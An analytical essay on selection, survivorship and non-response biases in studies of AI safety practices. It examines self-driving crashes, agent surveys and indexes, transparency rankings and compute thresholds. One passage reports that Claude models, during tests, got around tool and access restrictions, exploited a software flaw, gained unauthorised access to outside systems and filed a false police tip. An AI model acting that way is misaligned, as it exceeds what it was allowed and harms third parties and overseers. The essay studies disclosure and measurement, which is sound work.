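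A study of these companies would miss the death in Tempe and much of what came before it. NTSB investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor, involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. These events are on the public record largely because of the later death. Arizona officials told the investigators that they had collected no safety information from the driverless-car companies.

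The disappearance of Uber and Cruise is weaker evidence than it seems, because operators often disappear. The California DMV counted 64 companies with permits to test with a safety driver in early 2020. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* reported 38 in early 2024, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed 30 in March 2025. Nine of those 30 had gone by October 2026, and five new ones had arrived. If three in ten permit holders can leave in under 20 months, the exit of two particular companies over several years is not very surprising, whatever their safety records. Uber and Cruise are also well known partly because of their accidents, so we can't tell from them whether operators without an accident last any longer.

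California's lists don't include reasons for leaving, and a company can leave them without closing. Mobileye and Valeo, two of the nine, are big suppliers to carmakers and don't need a Californian test permit to stay in business. Companies also change names. AutoX and Apollo seem to have become Tensor and AutoMo, which have permission to run driverless tests in the same places and conditions. A researcher who treated those two as closures would count 11 exits instead of nine.

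Counts of AI start-up closures in general have the same limitation. They show how often companies close, but the survival factor depends on how much more often companies close after an accident, and whether a safety practice changes that. Serious accidents are unlikely to explain most departures from the Californian lists, but the lists alone can't rule this out.

Success can remove developers from the data as well. Each year California publishes the number of times safety drivers had to take control of test cars. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that these reports are not designed for comparing companies. Companies don't have to report these events for cars running under a deployment permit, so an operator's driving drops out of the reports as it moves from testing to serving the public. The reports can therefore omit the best systems along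 with the failed ones. In February 2026 the DMV was proposing to replace the reports with measures that include system failures and miles travelled during deployment.

### Commercial exits and large survivors

The reason developers close affects what a researcher would find among the survivors. The table shows how much under four patterns of closure, using the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary developers, half of whom use a safety practice.

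| Which developers close | Surviving users with an accident | Surviving non-users with an accident | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.26 |
| A fifth of all developers, at random | 40 of 400 (10%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.26 |
| A fifth of users, because the practice is costly | 40 of 400 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.26 |
| Mostly small developers that had an accident | 38 of 488 (7.8%) | 51 of 401 (12.7%) | 0.58 |
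| 40% of developers that had no accident | 50 of 320 (15.6%) | 150 of 360 (41.7%) | 0.26 |

Purely commercial closures do little to distort the comparison. If they happen at random, they only shrink the sample. If they happen because the practice is expensive, the accident rates are still right, but the practice looks less common than it was, with 44% of survivors using it instead of 50%.

The practice looks less effective than it is when large developers are both more likely to use it and more likely to survive an accident. In the row where mostly small developers close, 80% of users and 20% of non-users are large. Size doesn't affect the chance of an accident, but a large developer has a 90% chance of surviving one and a small developer has a 20% chance. The practice cuts the odds of an accident by 74% but appears to cut them by only 42%, because a larger share of users' accidents stays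 in the data. Comparing large developers only with each other would remove the distortion here.

The last row follows the Oregon pattern. Its odds ratio is correct, but the gap in accident rates grows from 20 percentage points to 26, so a regulator would overestimate the benefit of making the practice compulsory.

Real companies are harder to classify because a parent company can outlast its self-driving unit. Uber and GM both survived, and GM still sells its Super Cruise driver assistance on more than 20 models. A study that counted parent companies would include both and find that serious accidents don't close large developers, but a study that counted self-driving units would find that both were gone. Rich parent companies seem to have kept the units running longer, as Uber's lasted almost three years after its crash. A survey in 2019 could have included Uber's unit and GM's unit, Cruise,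 but a survey in 2026 would include neither.

### Models that were held back or withdrawn

An AI system can also disappear while its developer does well. The software Uber was running in Tempe could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be crossing the road, and it was designed not to use emergency braking when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber changed both behaviors, and in its simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Outsiders know what was wrong with the old version because federal investigators examined it. There may be no comparable account when a developer quietly replaces a faulty model that has not caused a death.

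Models that a developer never releases leave even less evidence. They have no customers to report faults, they cause no public accidents, and outside researchers can't test them. This matters most for studies of testing, because one purpose of testing is to stop dangerous models from being released.

Suppose that developers test 100 models before release and that 20 of them would cause a serious accident. The tests catch ten of the 20, and the developers hold those ten back, which prevents half of the accidents. Someone who reads only the safety documents of the 90 released models will find no test that uncovered a serious danger, and may conclude that testing is a formality. Comparing accident rates would give a much better answer. If 20 of 100 untested models cause an accident, the rates among released models are 11% with testing and 20% without, a reduction of 44% instead of the true 50%.

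Withdrawal after release is a little more visible, since there may be complaints or news stories. But a study that tests the models available today will miss any that their developers have taken down. Some of those were withdrawn more for their age than for safety reasons.

### *Measuring Agents in Production*

The clearest case of a study that selects surviving systems is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). It covers AI agents, which combine a language model with tools and memory to carry out multi-step tasks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues wanted to find out which technical methods make deployments successful. They noted that agent deployments often fail or disappoint, and that companies publish little about how they build the agents that are in use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people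 who build agents.

The main results use only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. All 20 interviews also concerned live systems, 14 in production and six in pilots. Studying live systems is a sensible way to learn how working agents are built but a poor way to learn why they work, because the main results leave out systems that never reached deployment. If 68% of deployed agents have some feature, 68% of the failed ones may have it too.

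Pan and colleagues found that these agents were simple and had little autonomy. Of the deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used existing models without further training, and 16 gave their agents a fixed workflow instead of letting them plan freely. In the survey, 80% of respondents with deployed agents gave higher productivity as a reason for building them. About half of the systems served the organisation's own employees, and two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond.

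Human reviewers helped evaluate 74% of deployed systems, while 52% used another language model as a judge, often alongside people. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback or on trials comparing two versions. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top challenge for 38% of respondents. Teams managed the risk mostly by restricting what an agent could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could propose a repair but an engineer had to make it.

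The interviews do provide some evidence about why teams made these choices. Teams said that further training took a lot of work and that they had to redo it whenever the underlying model changed. Two teams had built prototypes with an outside framework and replaced it with their own code for production. Because each switch happened within a single project, it is more informative than a comparison between projects. But a team whose agent never worked might have given the same reasons for the same choices.

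Several percentages are based on few answers. The 74% is 23 of 31 systems, and the 38% is 11 of 29. Every question about the agents was optional in practice, and the evaluation questions came in a second part that respondents could decline. Only 111 of the 306 respondents gave their system's stage of development. Of those, 77% had a system in production or a pilot, which is a high share if deployments often fail. The survey instructions may have contributed to this. Respondents who worked on several agents had to choose one, and the suggested choices were the most familiar agent or the one closest to production with the most users.

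Pan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that respondents probably came disproportionately from their own professional networks, that the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and that practices may have changed since 2025. They ask readers to treat the findings as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is useful when read that way. But readers could easily misuse the headline findings as a recipe for success, and the stated aim of finding out what makes deployments successful encourages this.

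### Deployed agents against the rest

An appendix to the study gives results for all the responses, including prototypes, research projects and retired systems. Compared with the deployed systems alone, agents in this full set more often ran for tens of steps or without a limit, and human evaluation was somewhat less common. In the full set, 34% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative that didn't use agents, such as existing software or a person doing the job, against 38.7% for deployed systems.

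These comparisons make the differences look smaller than they are because the deployed systems are in both groups. The baseline figures fit 12 of 31 deployed systems and 16 of all 47. Subtracting one from the other leaves 4 of 16, or 25%, among the rest. The gap is then 13.7 percentage points, about three times the 4.7 points between "deployed" and "all". In general:

deployed rate − overall rate = (share of the sample that is not deployed) × (deployed rate − rate among the rest)

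Here that is 16/47 × 13.7, which gives the same 4.7. The same applies to the number of steps, where 60 of the 89 answers came from deployed systems. Multiplying the difference between the deployed systems and the full set by about three gives the difference between the deployed systems and the other 29.

Pan and colleagues argue that tolerance for slow responses is not an artefact of looking only at deployed systems, since it is just as common in the full set. Overlap also weakens this argument, because 53 of the 84 answers on that question came from deployed systems. If the other 31 answers differed from those by 20 percentage points, the full set would differ from the deployed systems by only about seven points.

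The 13.7-point gap is still not a reliable estimate. If two more of the 16 had made the comparison, the rate would have been 37.5% and the gap would have almost disappeared. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −14 to +41 points. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.52, which means that differences at least this large would turn up about half the time if the two groups were the same. A survey would need around 180 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 39% and 25%.

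A larger survey of the same kind would still not show that the practice helped systems reach deployment, because many of the other systems had not failed. Some were prototypes that may since have gone into production, and others were research projects that were never meant to. Respondents who gave no stage may also be in this group. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams experiment with more autonomy early on and tighten the limits before release, and that early projects may not yet have compared their agent with anything. If so, teams add step limits as they prepare agents for deployment, and an agent without them might have been just as likely to get there.

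The fairest comparison would record the step limits and testing of a set of prototypes at the start, then follow each one until it went into production or was abandoned. Retired systems would be a partial substitute. Researchers could learn more about why agents fail from even a few of them than from a much larger number of unfinished prototypes. The questionnaire offered "retired or sunset" as an answer for agents that their owners had decommissioned, cancelled or replaced, but Pan and colleagues did not report those systems separately.

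## What happens when developers are picked by revenue, valuation or fame?

A study limited to deployed systems can still have too many to examine. The website AIAgentsList.com lists more than 600 AI agents, while *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30. The obvious way to shorten such a list is by size, taking the companies with the most revenue, the highest valuation or the best-known products. This distorts the findings even if no developer has closed, because the researcher never examines the small ones that are still operating.

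### Size is partly a result of past conduct

A company's valuation reflects its history. A serious accident can drive away customers and investors, and a record of testing may help keep them. Someone who samples today's large developers is therefore selecting partly on the outcome they want to study.

The formula for survivors also works here, with the chance of becoming large replacing the chance of surviving. In the example of 1,000 imaginary developers, accidents again happen to 10% of those that use the practice and 30% of those that don't, but this time all the developers stay in business. A developer with no accident has a 20% chance of becoming large. An accident cuts that chance to 12% for users, which can show customers what precautions they took, and to 4% for non-users. The large developers are then 96 users and 76 non-users, with six accidents in each group. Their accident rates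 are 6.3% and 7.9%, and the odds ratio is 0.78 instead of 0.26. Among large developers, the practice appears to prevent about a fifth of accidents, although it actually prevents two thirds.

A serious accident does not always push a developer's valuation below a study's threshold. Uber's self-driving unit would have met a $1 billion threshold both in the year after its fatal crash and when Uber sold it. A low threshold probably excludes more young companies that had an early accident and never grew than established ones that lost value after an accident. Those young companies are hard to find afterwards.

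Fame can have the opposite effect, because accidents attract attention. Suppose ten of 100 little-known agents have an accident, and the publicity makes five of those ten famous. Five of the other 90 become famous because people like them. Half of the famous agents have then had an accident, compared with a tenth of all 100.

Both distortions depend on when the researcher measures size. If a researcher picks the largest developers of 2023 and follows them until 2026, accidents after 2023 can't affect which developers are in the sample, as they can if the researcher picks the largest developers in 2026.

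### Large developers can afford more documents

Safety frameworks, outside audits and system cards (a developer's reports on how it tested a system and what risks it found) take staff time and money. A count of published documents at large developers will tend to overstate how common they are among all developers. The count may also be a poor guide to how much testing any developer does, because a company of six people may test its product thoroughly without writing anything down.

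Studying only large developers removes some of the confounding by money, because it compares rich companies with each other. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much accidents have affected which companies are rich, and on whether the remaining companies vary enough. If nearly every large developer has a safety framework, very few are left without one for comparison.

### More users mean more recorded failures

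Suppose a large developer's agent performs 50 million tasks a month and a small developer's performs one million. Both agents fail seriously once in every million tasks, so the large developer has 50 failures a month and the small one has one. Journalists and security researchers watch the large developer more closely, and 40% of its failures become public, against 10% of the small one's. The public record will then show about 20 failures a month at the large developer and one every ten months at the small one. Dividing by the number of tasks removes most of this gap, but the large developer's failure rate still appears four times as high.

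The problem is worse when a dataset records only whether a system has had any known incident. Suppose the large developer makes its agent ten times safer than the small developer's, but the agent still fails five times a month and two of those failures become public on average. If failures happen independently, the chance that at least one becomes public in a given month is 86% for the large developer and about 10% for the small one, so the safer agent looks much worse in the dataset.

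### The 2025 AI Agent Index

All of this is relevant to the AI Agent Index, a public database that academic researchers compile. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. To be included, an agent had to be available on 31 December 2025.

Fame had already influenced the researchers' initial list of 95 candidate agents. To find these agents, they asked AI research tools for the most significant ones available, and one prompt requested a focus on "those used by many people or from notable companies". They then checked the list against other databases and consulted two experts on Chinese AI.

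Each agent had to pass an impact test by meeting at least one of several conditions. An agent passed if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, appeared in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, belonged to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, or had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments or a similar set of Chinese commitments. An agent also passed if it had at least 10,000 searches, or at least 20,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

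Selecting developers by group membership can bias a study of safety documentation. Staufer and colleagues counted safety frameworks, among other things, and an agent could qualify for their study because its developer had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish such a framework. The effect may be small, since most signatories are worth more than $1 billion and would have qualified anyway.

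The 65 rejected candidates are not a sample of small developers' agents, because agents also had to be public, usable without programming skills, suited to general tasks and able to work with little supervision. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, for example, was rejected because it only writes code.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Fifteen of the 30 agents refer to a safety framework, and eight have known incidents or reported security concerns. If small developers publish less, the share of empty fields among all agents is higher than 56%, so the paper's main criticism, that developers disclose little about safety, probably holds despite the selection. The proportion of agents that refer to a safety framework is more likely to make the industry look better than it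 is.

### Do the best-documented agents have the incidents?

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. It has a recorded incident, in which attackers used it in a cyber-espionage campaign. Manus, which tied with a Moonshot AI agent for the least information, also has one. Sorting the eight agents with incidents by type gives no clearer pattern.

| Type of agent | Number in the index | Empty safety fields | Agents with incidents or concerns |
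|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 3 (25%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | 3 (23%) |

Chat agents are the best documented of the three types, but their incident rate falls between those of the other two. There are only five browser agents, so one more or one fewer incident would change their rate by 20 percentage points.

Comparing incidents among agents with and without system cards seems a more direct test, but the result depends on how one product name is read, so any association is not worth explaining. Staufer and colleagues name four agents that have their own card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their list of incidents includes "OpenAI ChatGPT". If that covers ChatGPT Agent, two of the four agents with a card had an incident, compared with six of the other 26, so the rate is about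 twice as high for agents with a card. If it doesn't, the figures are one in four and seven in 26, which are nearly equal.

Even a strong association would not show that documentation fails to prevent incidents, partly because "known incidents" is one of the eight safety fields. Having an incident therefore makes an agent look better documented. Manus has information in only one field, which seems to be the record of its incident. A repeat of the comparison should exclude that field from the documentation score.

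The incidents also differ in kind. The campaign involving Claude Code was deliberate misuse, while the entry for Perplexity's browser, Comet, rests on weaknesses that security researchers demonstrated. One of those reports came from Brave, which makes a rival browser. A little-known agent with the same weakness might have no competitor with a reason to look for it. Developers may also have produced some of the documents after an incident, or because of it, as with Uber's safety department. To test whether documentation works, a researcher would need to know what each developer had in place beforehand, how much people used the agent and how closely outsiders watched it.

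### Why choose the largest agents?

Staufer and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the most widely deployed agents probably have the greatest impact, and that studying fewer agents let them study each in more depth. This is a good reason to examine large agents, but it doesn't quite fit the figures they report. If the aim is to describe what protects the typical user, an agent with 100 million users should count for far more than one with 10,000, but the index counts them equally. It can also include an agent that hardly anyone uses if its developer is worth $1 billion.

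The defence also assumes that the biggest systems pose the biggest risks. Staufer and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an agent that drew wide concern in early 2026, just after their cut-off date. A threshold based on searches or stars can include such an agent only after it becomes famous.

The index acknowledges most of these limits. It says that its criteria favour well-funded companies and established products, and that smaller or newer agents may differ in transparency or bring new risks. Measures of public interest favour consumer products over those sold to businesses. Public information can omit tests that developers keep private, so the index distinguishes "none found" from a confirmed absence. It also notes that systems used only inside leading AI companies are much more opaque than the ones it studied.

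### Comparing the 2024 and 2025 indexes

The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had no threshold for size. It documented 67 systems available at the end of 2024, 49 from companies and 18 from academic projects. Fame still had some influence, because the researchers used their discretion over borderline cases only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

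Putting the two editions side by side suggests that safety practices improved quickly.

| Public information about | 2024 index | 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| A safety policy or framework | 13 of 67 (19%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Internal safety test results | 5 of 67 (7%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| External safety testing | 6 of 67 (9%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Much of the rise in the first row could come from the change of sample. Academic projects have little reason to publish a corporate safety policy, and the 2025 edition concentrates on commercial products. If all 13 policies in 2024 belonged to companies, 27% of company systems already had one that year, and dropping the academic projects accounts for about seven points of the 31-point rise.

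The impact test could account for the rest. If 26 of the 49 company systems would have passed it in 2024, including all 13 with a policy, then half of the qualifying systems would have had a policy that year, the same share as in 2025. Casper and colleagues published their raw data, so a researcher could find out by applying the 2025 test to the 2024 systems. The researcher would also need to check the definitions, since Staufer and colleagues kept only nine of the old fields unchanged.

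The problem is clearest in the figures for internal tests. Five systems had published results in each edition, but the percentage more than doubled because the total number of systems fell from 67 to 30. Casper and colleagues noted that most of the systems with formal, publicly reported safety testing came from a few large companies. Removing small developers from the total was therefore bound to raise the percentage.

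Staufer and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain a fall in their response rate. Of the companies they contacted, 23% replied in any form, compared with 36% of developers in 2024. They attribute the fall to the loss of academic groups, which had replied more often. The safety figures need the same caution. Incidents can't be compared between the two years because the 2024 edition did not record them.

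### Press reports as a sample

Researchers who study accidents directly often use incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a public catalogue that relies heavily on press reports. For a failure to reach such a database, someone has to notice it and connect it with an AI system, and a journalist has to think it worth reporting. Each of these steps is more likely when the developer is famous.

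Incidents involving AI systems can go unnoticed, as a false tip to the Philadelphia police shows. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information about a case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it in October.

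Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to the police statement in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed it, the press probably wouldn't have reported it, and a database would have had nothing to include. The same disclosure from a less well-known developer might not have attracted national coverage.

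Press reports are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often it happens and worse evidence of which developers have it most. If a researcher finds 30 reported incidents at one company and two at another, the difference could reflect the companies' accidents, their number of users, journalists' interest in them, or some mix of these, and the counts alone can't separate them.

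### Self-reports depend on how hard developers look

The Philadelphia tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Because these events occurred in tests and internal use, studies of publicly available products would have missed them.

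Anthropic's earlier search for more serious incidents shows that the number found depends on the search. The company started looking after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic says it began its review on 23 July 2026, though the earliest incidents it then knew of dated back to April. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

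The scan had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of those for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

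The incident rate was one in 47,000 transcripts for the first scan and one in 120 million for the last. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the models had not become safer. Most of the added transcripts came from work that was unlikely to produce this kind of incident. A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model could reach the internet.

Anthropic's wider search covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so its count of severe incidents in those records may be nearly complete. A count of four, or zero, from a developer that has never searched would be much less informative. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. That is only a suspicion, but the fourth incident went undetected for more than half a year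 at Anthropic, which then chose to publish it.

This bias is unavoidable for some safety practices, because the practice itself detects accidents. In the example of the 1,000 developers, the practice could be monitoring, which both prevents accidents and reveals them. Users have 50 accidents and non-users have 150. If users detect 90% of theirs and non-users detect 30%, each group reports 45. Monitoring then appears to have no effect, although it prevents two thirds of accidents, every developer is in the sample and every report is honest. If users detected slightly more of their accidents, monitoring would look harmful.

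Anthropic says it will publish such findings regularly, with criteria for what it reports and when. That would help researchers if they could also see how much the company searched each time. Many of the October cases will be hard to match with other records because Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations involved to protect their systems.

### Legal thresholds create new samples

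Laws now partly determine what researchers will be able to see about AI developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

New York's legislature originally based its RAISE Act on a threshold of $100 million in computing spending by a developer. Amendments that the governor agreed in December 2025 replaced this threshold with California's revenue figure. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of such models must evaluate them and report serious incidents.

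There are good reasons to put heavier duties on large companies, which can bear the cost and whose failures may affect more people. But it will be hard to judge from the resulting records whether safety frameworks work. Every developer above California's revenue threshold must have a framework, so the records contain no large developers without one for comparison. Most developers below the compute threshold have no duty under SB 53 to report incidents, so comparing them with the large ones would make frameworks appear to cause accidents.

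The most useful comparison would be with developers that have to report incidents but don't have to publish a framework. Under California's law, these are companies that train very large models but have revenue of less than $500 million. There are probably few of them, and they depend on investors rather than customers, which may affect how they behave.

Thresholds based on computing power can also exclude very capable models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed that figure. A sample based on California's threshold might therefore include the strongest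 models but miss many that people use every day.

The effect of this filter also changes over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then two years after a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, an equally capable one will take a quarter as many. The newer model would fall below California's threshold but above the EU's. A researcher who used a fixed threshold to decide which incidents to count could see them decline simply because developers had become more efficient.

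Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has argued that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high to use alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that relying on it had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

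Replacing computing power with another technical measure doesn't necessarily solve this. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities. o3 had a higher, and so worse, loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A study of all models with a loss below 0.88 would include GPT-4.5 and leave out the more capable o3.

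Outside researchers can rarely check which models a compute threshold excludes, because the leading labs usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. For the same reason, McCandlish could not compare Anthropic's figures with those of its rivals.

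## What happens when developers decide whether to take part?

A researcher who surveys developers about their safety practices doesn't control who answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 developers test thoroughly before release, and 60% of them answer the survey, compared with 20% of the rest. The researcher hears from 24 developers that test thoroughly and 12 that don't, and reports that two thirds of developers test thoroughly. Survey researchers call this non-response bias.

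Developers that answer can also look safer when they are no different from the others. Suppose 40% of developers test thoroughly, whether or not they answer, and the researcher uses public documents to assess those that don't. If half of the silent developers that test thoroughly publish nothing about it, the researcher will find thorough testing at 40% of the developers that answered but only 20% of the rest. The difference is a measurement error, but it looks as if safer developers were more willing to answer.

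Refusals can also distort the measured link between a safety practice and accidents. Among the 1,000 imaginary developers, the true odds ratio is 0.26. Suppose that only 20% of the developers with an accident and no safety practice answer, because they would have to admit to both, while 60% of the others do. The researcher then finds accidents at 30 of 300 users of the practice and 30 of 240 non-users. The odds ratio rises to 0.78, which hides most of the benefit.

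Surveys of individuals give some evidence of self-selection. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), people who said they would probably join a survey panel that mixes humans and AI had a more positive attitude to AI (an average score of 3.63) than people who said they probably wouldn't (3.13). For companies, two public rankings are more informative because they also include scores for some developers that refused to take part.

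### Who is in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large, general AI models on which companies build other products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores their developers out of 100, with a point for each kind of information they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers to write reports on their own practices. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. That is 30% of those asked, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

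Wan and colleagues used public information to score six other companies they considered important. They chose xAI and Anthropic for their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. The remaining ten received no score. Of the nine that the paper names, Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. A developer could therefore avoid a low score by refusing to take part, unless the researchers thought it too important to leave out.

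One company said that it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. The third answer casts some doubt on one of the main findings, that developers selling mainly to businesses are much more transparent than the rest. All four such developers in the index wrote their own reports, so the finding may hold only for those willing to take part.

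Wan and colleagues also limited the index to active companies by excluding developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025. This adds a survival filter, because a developer that stopped releasing models after a serious accident would drop out of the index, whatever its earlier practices.

A company that does not reply may have been more open in the past. Stability AI, which did not reply in 2025, was one of four companies to score well above average in the first edition, in 2023. It may have changed since then. Meta came first in 2023 but scored only 31 in 2025, even though it wrote its own report.

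### Why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher

Scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the highest in the index's history. The seven companies that volunteered to write their own reports averaged 54, while the six that didn't averaged 25. If Wan and colleagues had scored only the volunteers, they would have reported an average of 54 instead of 41. Much of the gap between the two groups comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other four volunteers averaged 37, and Anthropic, which didn't write its own report, outscored all four with 46.

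Wan and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because companies' reports included information that was not otherwise public or was hard to find. For 59% of the indicators about how companies build their models, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its release and use.

Their other explanation is that the companies that didn't write reports are less transparent in general. To check this, they looked at six indicators that require a company to have already published something, such as its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

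This is a sensible test, but six indicators are too few to show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The difference of 1.1 points is about 18% of the six available, compared with a gap of 29 points out of 100 on the whole index. By that measure, general openness would explain a bit more than half of the gap. However, all 13 companies earned the points for terms of use and a change log. On the other four indicators, the difference is about 27%, so general openness would explain nearly all of the gap.

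There is better evidence that taking part raises a company's score. Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies a draft of their scores and invited corrections. Scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A few of the changes came from applying the criteria more consistently, but most followed from what the companies told the researchers. Six of the companies had not written reports. Two of these, Anthropic and DeepSeek, responded at this stage and ended up with the highest scores of the six, averaging 39 against 18 for the other four.

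A silent company's score also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for information about it. Wan and colleagues searched for information on the six companies, had an AI agent do the same, and used both sets of findings. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information the agent had missed for eight. With a less thorough search, the silent companies would probably have scored lower.

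When a company takes part in a transparency study, part of the increase in its score is real, because the researchers publish its report and this makes the company more transparent. The score can mislead when someone uses it to judge how carefully a company tests its models, because a company can run tests without reporting them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on safety more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The grades convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

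The institute mainly selects companies that have the most capable models, or that used to and are still investing heavily. It used a public leaderboard from April 2026 and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Developers that fall behind can disappear from the index, just as small ones are left out when researchers select by revenue, but refusing to cooperate does not keep a company out.

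A developer's decision whether to take part affects the evidence that reviewers see. The institute sent the companies a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered. Those five took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be one in 126. But Z.ai came fifth with 0.88, barely ahead of Alibaba Cloud in sixth with 0.87.

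Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. It is one of ten in the information-sharing area, and reviewers decide how much weight to give each. If they weighted all ten equally, getting an A+ rather than an F for answering would raise a company's overall score by 4.3/10/6, or 0.07 points. That is far too little to explain the 1.25-point gap between the average scores of companies that answered and those that didn't, but it could easily have put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

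The answers can affect other grades as well. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind gave the institute some details through the survey or related documents. Answering can also hurt a company. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. For Mistral, which didn't answer, the institute recorded only that it had found no information.

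### Companies that started or stopped answering

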